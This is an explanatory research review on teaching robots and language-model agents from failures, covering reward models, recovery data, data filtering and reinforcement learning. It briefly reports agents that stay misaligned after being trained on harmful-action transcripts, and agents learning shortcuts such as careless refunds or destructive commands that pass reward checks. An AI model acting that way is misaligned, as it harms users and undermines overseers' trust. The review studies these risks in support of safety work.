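Lee and colleagues create examples of failure by pairing existing robot videos with different instructions. If a robot has put a pepper in a pot, the video becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot". They also cut successful videos short. Their reward models score the final state from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They also added 7,337 runs from RoboArena, a collection of successful and failed real robot trials that people had scored.

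They then retrained the smaller of their two models with some of the manufactured failures removed. The table shows how far, on average, its scores were from the correct ones.

| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on real RoboArena runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which come from a single type of robot, are too narrow to teach a general reward model. That may be right, but the same process made both the training examples and the failures in the rest of the benchmark, so some of the improvement could come from learning how that process works. On real attempts, the manufactured failures made almost no difference. All three versions also trained on real failures, so the comparison doesn't show how well manufactured ones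 work alone.

The larger model was accurate enough to be useful in training. A real robot that learned from its scores raised its success rate from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person judged each attempt instead, the robot reached 75% and 90%.

### Comparing successes with real failures

When a robot picks up a marker, carries it halfway and drops it, it is hard to say how much progress the failed attempt made, but it was clearly worse than a successful one. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a reward model both to predict progress and to pick the better of two videos. Their dataset has more than a million recordings, including many failures by real robots, and they added rewound videos.

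They tested three versions of the model on recordings from new scenes.

| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful videos | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Both measures have a maximum of 1. The ranking score doubled, but the scores on successful videos hardly changed, so testing only on successful videos would not have revealed the improvement.

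The better rankings also helped a real robot learn. Over about 45 minutes of practice, its success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's rewards, while RoboReward's rewards led to 55%. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object.

Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to detect failures in 100 real attempts, 70 of which had failed. It scored an average F1 of 0.81, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures detected. Robometer did better than the other models tested, which averaged between 0.16 and 0.74. But if failures count as the positive cases, as is usual in failure detection, an alarm that went off on every attempt would score about 0.82, so Robometer's score doesn't show that it could reliably tell when to stop a robot.

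### Learning from the robot's own mistakes

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They first trained a value model on demonstrations, then repeated these steps:

1. Let the robot attempt the task, and record whether it succeeded. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
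2. Retrain the value model on all the data, with a large penalty at the end of each failed attempt.
3. Use the value model to label each recorded action according to whether it improved the robot's prospects by enough. Actions taken by the operator always get the better label.
4. Train the policy on all the actions with these labels, and ask it for the better kind when it runs.

As in DAgger, the robot's own behaviour determines which mistakes enter the data. The value model also changes from estimating how well a human operator would do to estimating how well a mixture of the operator and the robot would do. This partly corrects its overestimates for states from which only a person could recover.

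Training on the robot's own attempts roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks. In one test, a T-shirt was laid out in a way that often led the robot to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of training with 600 attempts each and no human corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. These gains come from both additional policy training and a better value model, so they don't show how much the value model contributed.

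*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robots playing chess, found no such gain. A large value model memorised its training episodes, much as AlphaGo's network had memorised games, which made its labels uninformative. The researchers then trained a smaller model more briefly, but policies trained with its labels only matched behaviour cloning.

*RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected far more failures by running a robot policy in simulation, where it failed in 85,969 of 124,354 attempts. The paper tested how accurately reward models classified attempts as failures or successes, averaging the accuracy on each so that guessing scores 50%. RoboReward's larger model scored 50.6% and Robometer 71.1%, while a new model trained on part of this collection scored 97.7%.

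The comparison gives the new model an advantage, because the test attempts came from the same tasks, simulator and robot policy as its training data. The comparison still shows that a model trained on other failures may be little better than guessing in a new setting.

For 29,500 of the attempts, Zhao and colleagues also labelled anything that went wrong, such as a slipping grasp or the wrong object. Training the model to predict these labels did not make it better at recognising success. But when they used the predictions to penalise a robot policy during training, its success rate averaged 50.6% across five simulated tasks, compared with about 40% when the reward covered only progress and success.

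### Failed tasks and dangerous states

Nearly all of these failures were easy to collect. The policy run by Zhao and colleagues failed 69% of the time, so they only had to run it and save the results. Real robots can take more work, because someone may have to unfold a shirt or pick up a toy after each attempt. Nobody can collect examples of a gripper closing on a child's hand by running a policy and saving its failures.

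The methods for creating artificial failures don't supply such examples either. Rewinding or shortening a safe video gives another safe video, and changing the instruction makes the video an example of the wrong task. The random shifts used by Luo and colleagues might produce a dangerous state, but its value would still depend only on distance.

The scores also leave out how bad a failure is. On the scale used by Lee and colleagues, a robot that never moves gets 1, and so does one that smashes a plate without getting any closer to its goal. A robot that puts a mug in the sink could still get 5 if it hit someone on the way, because the score depends only on the final state.

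Amin and colleagues give every failed attempt at a task the same penalty, whether the robot spilled the coffee or ran out of time. If a fast way of making coffee spills it on someone 5% of the time, and a slow way never spills but runs out of time 10% of the time, a robot trained on this reward would prefer the fast way. Zhao and colleagues add penalties for particular kinds of failure but limit their size, so an injury could not count as thousands of times worse than a slipped grasp.

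Preventing an injury also requires a warning before the robot acts. *FIERCE* (2026) distinguishes scoring what a robot has already done, as Robometer does, from predicting the risk of an action it is considering. Such a prediction needs evidence of the results of dangerous actions, which could come from simulated accidents or from people's labels of imagined situations. *FIERCE* also cites a detector that learns from successful demonstrations, without examples of accidents, and uses the model's uncertainty to flag likely failures. But uncertainty alone doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar tablecloth from an unfamiliar hand under the gripper.

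## Language-model agents trained on expert examples

*Language-model agents* are language models that act by writing commands, such as clicks on a web page, calls to a booking system or lines of code. Failures are easier to collect from software than from robots, because a program can reset a test website instantly. Even so, developers often start training these agents on transcripts of successful work.

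*Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop. A customer wants a medium white T-shirt for under $40. The expert searches for white T-shirts, sees that everything on the first page costs too much, goes to the next page, picks a $30 shirt, chooses the size and buys it. The transcript records each page and the command that followed it.

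*Supervised fine-tuning* adjusts an existing language model so that the expert's commands become more probable. It minimises

−Σ m_l × log π(t_l | t_<l)

where t_l is the l-th token (a word or part of one) in the transcript, t_<l is everything before it, and π is the probability the model gives it. The mask m_l is 1 for tokens in the expert's commands and 0 for the website's replies. This is behaviour cloning, with the whole transcript so far as the state. The expert may be a person, a hand-written program or a stronger language model.

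### After the first wrong click

Suppose a customer wants a wall lamp and the agent opens the page for a table lamp. If the experts never opened the wrong product, the agent has no example of going back. One error leads to situations where another is more likely, as it does when a car drifts out of its lane. An agent that works through text also rereads the transcript before every command, so a failed command can affect later ones even if it changed nothing on the website.

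*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in ALFWorld, a text-only household simulation with tasks such as putting two books on a bed. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 40.1% of tasks when none of its commands failed, but only 6.7% when failed commands and error messages made up at least 40% of the transcript.

Harder tasks could explain that gap, so the researchers also interrupted runs and inserted failed commands that changed nothing in the house. The model then continued from the same situation with the same number of moves left. One inserted failure lowered its success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. The drop was 1.9 to 3.8 points smaller with neutral text of the same length. Failures in the transcript therefore lower the success rate themselves, but by much less than the original 33-point gap suggests.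 This model wasn't fine-tuned on expert transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training makes the effect worse.

### Trying the commands the expert did not use

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) proposes letting the agent find out what other commands do. At each state in the expert's transcripts, a program tries several alternatives to the expert's command and records what the website or tool returns. This requires no rewards and, unlike DAgger, no further help from the expert. The agent can learn from the results in two ways.

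In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict the text that follows each command. For example, at a desk with three books on it, the expert takes a book, but the model also learns that examining a drawer returns the message that nothing happens. The model then goes through the usual fine-tuning on the expert's commands. In ALFWorld, the 21,031 expert steps and eight alternatives to each produced 189,279 examples.

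In *self-reflection*, the model receives the results of the expert's command and of a few alternatives, and explains why the expert's choice was better. For example, it might write that a $30 red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget, while the expert's $15 blue shirt does not. The model then trains on the explanation and the expert's command together.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three small models in the main tests. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, except those for the search questions, which are F1 scores for the answers.

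| Environment | Imitation only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (search questions) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
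| WebShop (shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation in every environment with all three models, using the same number of training steps. On ALFWorld tasks chosen to differ from the training tasks, world modelling raised this model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%. In WebShop, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation of the full set.

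The comparisons also show that a cloned agent can be brittle. When Zhang and colleagues made the cloned model reason at greater length before each command than the expert transcripts did, its success rate in WebShop fell from 47.3% to zero. Training on explanations that the model wrote without seeing what the alternatives led to lowered the rate to 25.0%. The gains from self-reflection therefore seem to depend on observing consequences, not just on adding explanations.

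One weakness is that the prompt requires the model to justify the expert's command, even if an alternative was just as good. Self-reflection worked best with two to four alternatives, partly because larger sets sometimes included other commands that would have succeeded. The alternatives also go only one step off the expert's path. The agent can learn that a click opens the wrong lamp's page, but it gets no example of what to do from there. The training probably helps it avoid mistakes more than recover from them.

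### Good steps in failed attempts

Expert transcripts can include examples of recovery if developers keep the failures. A common method, *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, discards failed attempts. The agent first trains on the expert's successes, then attempts the tasks itself, adds its own successes to the data and repeats. Lan and colleagues point out that this favours easy tasks. In WebShop, their expert, GPT-4, solved only about 35% of the training tasks, and roughly half of the rest stayed unsolved after several rounds.

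GPT-4's failed attempts often contained steps the agent needed, such as going to the next page of results. In another failed attempt, the weaker model GPT-3.5 opened the page for a table lamp instead of a wall lamp, identified the error and went back to the search.

To find such steps, Lan and colleagues let the agent take over at five evenly spaced points in each expert attempt. If the agent can't solve a task from the beginning but succeeds from a later point, the expert's steps up to that point probably helped. If it succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the steps between them probably did harm, and the agent practises recovering from the later point. It trains only on the steps after that point in runs that eventually succeed, so it doesn't learn to copy the mistake.

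| Training data for the WebShop agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All GPT-4 attempts, including failures | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 successes only | 46.4% |
| GPT-4 successes and the agent's own | 53.6% |
| The same, plus selected steps from GPT-4 failures | 58.4% |
| The same, plus selected steps from GPT-3.5 attempts | 62.0% |

Attempts from the weaker expert, GPT-3.5, helped even though it completed only 23.2% of the tasks. A worse expert can provide examples of situations that a better one avoids, as noisy data can in offline reinforcement learning. But training the agent to copy GPT-4's failed attempts in full lowered its success rate from 46.4% to 37.2%, although it made no difference in a test with a quarter of the data.

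The selection is also affected by chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of success from each of two neighbouring points, it will succeed from the earlier one and fail from the later one a quarter of the time, even if the steps between them were harmless. This error does little harm, because the agent still trains only on runs that succeeded. A more serious problem is that success means only completing the task, so a run that completed it by a dangerous shortcut would count as a good example. The method also has to restore the environment to any earlier point, which is possible in a test shop but not in a live one, where purchases are real.

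### Mistakes followed by corrections

Developers can also write the mistakes themselves. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with school-level maths problems generated by a program, so that they knew exactly which steps were wrong. A common mistake in such problems is to start calculating a quantity before working out those it depends on. At each step of a correct solution, their program had a fixed probability of inserting such a mistake and a marker for going back before the correct step.

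They trained new models on these solutions and compared them with models trained on the same amount of error-free text, which therefore contained more problems. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems that needed 23, the models trained on error-free text had an accuracy of 78%, while those trained on solutions with a 50% probability of a false start reached between 94% and 95%.

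Training on false starts did not teach the models to make many mistakes. When the training data had a 20% probability of a false start, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. A correct step was still more likely than a false start at any point, and the false starts varied, so the models mostly wrote correct steps and used the marker when they made a mistake.

Ye and colleagues also found that the timing of corrections mattered. They took a model trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on corrections with LoRA, which saves computing by adjusting only a small number of added weights, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Retraining all the weights improved accuracy but needed about as much computing as the original training. If this holds for agents, developers can't easily add recovery skills at the end of training. Later agent experiments are somewhat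 more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues' methods improved a 70-billion-parameter web agent using LoRA alone, although they did not test recovery separately.

Corrections may also be easy to make. Ye and colleagues got nearly the same benefit by taking a later step from the same correct solution and inserting it too early as a fake mistake. Like Pomerleau's shifted road images, this turns flawless demonstrations into recovery data. But going back in a maths solution undoes the mistake completely, whereas an agent that has emailed the wrong customer must take a new action to address the mistake.

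### Harmful text in pretraining

Developers *pretrain* a language model on a vast amount of general text before any fine-tuning. They often filter toxic material out of this text, so the model, like one trained on careful experts, sees few bad examples.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding toxic text to training data. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. On one set of prompts, the model trained only on clean text scored 41.4 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, and a model trained on 10% toxic data scored 49.5.

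The order reversed with *steering*, which finds directions in the model's internal activity associated with toxicity and shifts the activity away from them as the model writes. Weak steering lowered the clean model's score to 36.3 and the other model's to 16.3. Stronger steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, but when both models' predictions had worsened by a similar amount, the scores were 19.8 and 8.2. Training on pairs of better and worse answers also worked better after some exposure to toxic text. With steering, the benefit shrank when the toxic share of the training text rose above 10%.

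Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, which makes toxicity easier to suppress without disturbing those concepts.

Filtering gave much better results for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing documents that contained terms related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining data. The models did no better than chance on one test of this knowledge and showed no measured loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related text, lasting more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

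O'Brien and colleagues suggest that both results can hold because toxicity is a tendency, whereas the biology consists of precise facts. A model can be abusive without much abuse in its training data, and examples of abuse help it recognise what to avoid. But it is unlikely to work out a laboratory technique that appeared only in documents it wasn't trained on.

Rathi and Radford (2026) offer another explanation in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical words and phrases from the pretraining text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The filtered model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The filtered model only had to distinguish unfamiliar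 words from familiar ones. Toxic text mostly combines familiar words in harmful ways, so a model can't reliably recognize it by looking for unfamiliar words.

Avoiding a harmful command is more like avoiding toxicity than forgetting a laboratory technique. An agent that can delete files already knows how to do damage, and needs to recognise when deleting them would be wrong. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly suggests that a model trained on almost no examples of AI behaviour in high-stakes settings probably does not know the considerations involved. It still describes filtering as useful for some text, such as detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's reasoning.

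Removing harmful actions from an agent's training transcripts may not remove their influence. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes agents fine-tuned on artificial transcripts from a language model instructed to act harmfully. Filtering out the harmful actions did not remove the misalignment that the transcripts caused. The tendency to act harmfully may have survived in the wording or in the order of tool calls, but the experiments did not establish which.

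### Judging unfamiliar text

Reward models for language usually start from a pretrained model, so gaps in the pretraining text can affect them as well as the agent. In the same filtering experiments, Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their models. The classifiers for filtered models distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as those for unfiltered models, but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A reward model with the same gap might detect that two answers were unfamiliar but be unable to identify which was more dangerous.

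Ye and colleagues trained a classifier to detect premature steps in maths solutions. It classified about 99% of all possible steps correctly, but detected only about 60% of the mistakes the model made. This is probably because the model seldom takes obviously wrong steps, so the mistakes it does make are hard to detect. Using such a classifier to trigger retries raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems only from 78% to 80%, a much smaller gain than a perfect detector would have given.

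Zhang and colleagues tried training an agent directly on preferences between commands, using pairs in which the expert's command counted as better than an alternative. This raised WebShop success from 47.3% to 53.1% at best, but training collapsed within tens of steps. Even if training had been stable, the pairs record only that the expert's command was better, not by how much. A command that buys a $30 shirt and one that empties a bank account could both appear as the worse option.

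These classifiers and preference tests are simpler than a full reward model judging long transcripts, so they show where such a model could fail but don't measure how often it does.

### Practising on the agent's own attempts

Many developers now follow expert training with reinforcement learning. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt relative to the others:

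A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

where R is the attempt's reward. Training makes the commands in attempts with a positive A more likely, and those in attempts with a negative A less likely. Since the agent reaches the states its own mistakes lead to, it can learn which of them it can recover from and how. This supplies much of what expert transcripts leave out.

The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's success rate in ALFWorld before and after this training.

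| Earlier training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No expert transcripts | 25.0% | 83.6% |
| Imitation only | 80.5% | 93.8% |
| World modelling | 85.9% | 97.7% |
| Self-reflection | 85.2% | 98.5% |

Reinforcement learning removed about two-thirds of the cloned agent's failures, but the agent still failed on about 6% of tasks. Agents that had tried alternative commands before reinforcement learning failed on about 2% afterward. Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking in WebShop and SearchQA.

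Wang and colleagues had less success when they rewarded only the final result. Of the six combinations of model and environment they tested, success rates rose in four and barely changed in the two that used ALFWorld, but failed commands took up a larger share of the transcript in all six. The reward may have done little to discourage errors, because a success earned the same amount with or without them.

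Their solution was to calculate a second score from the share of commands that ran without an error, and to combine it with the first:

A = (1 − λ) × A_success + λ × A_valid

where λ sets the weight on valid commands. With Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, this raised the success rate from 31.2% to 41.2% and cut the share of the transcript taken up by failures from 8.7% to 2.8%. But a valid command is not necessarily a safe one. A command that deletes a customer's records can run perfectly.

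Rare disasters are also hard to learn from. Suppose an agent frees disk space with a command that destroys important files once in 10,000 uses. If the agent attempts the task eight times, there is a 99.92% chance that nothing goes wrong. All eight attempts then earn the same reward, every A is zero, and training does nothing to discourage the command. Even after 8,000 attempts, there is a 45% chance that the command has never destroyed important files. In a million uses after release, the command would destroy them about 100 times.

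A developer could make a disaster more frequent in a test environment, but only after learning that it can happen. The environment must also include the consequences of the agent's actions. If an agent practises customer service with simulated customers and imaginary money, it may learn that a refund ends a complaint quickly and costs nothing. Zhang and colleagues note that most real-world settings for language agents lack reliable simulators and standard ways to reset them. Even a simple web form may appear to go through when one of the entries was wrong.

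An agent can't learn by making mistakes where mistakes are unacceptable even in training. Early experience has this problem too, although it needs no rewards. In ALFWorld, it involved trying 168,248 commands that the expert had not chosen. That is harmless in a simulated house, but on a live shopping site some such commands would buy things, and on a hospital's system some could change a patient's prescription.
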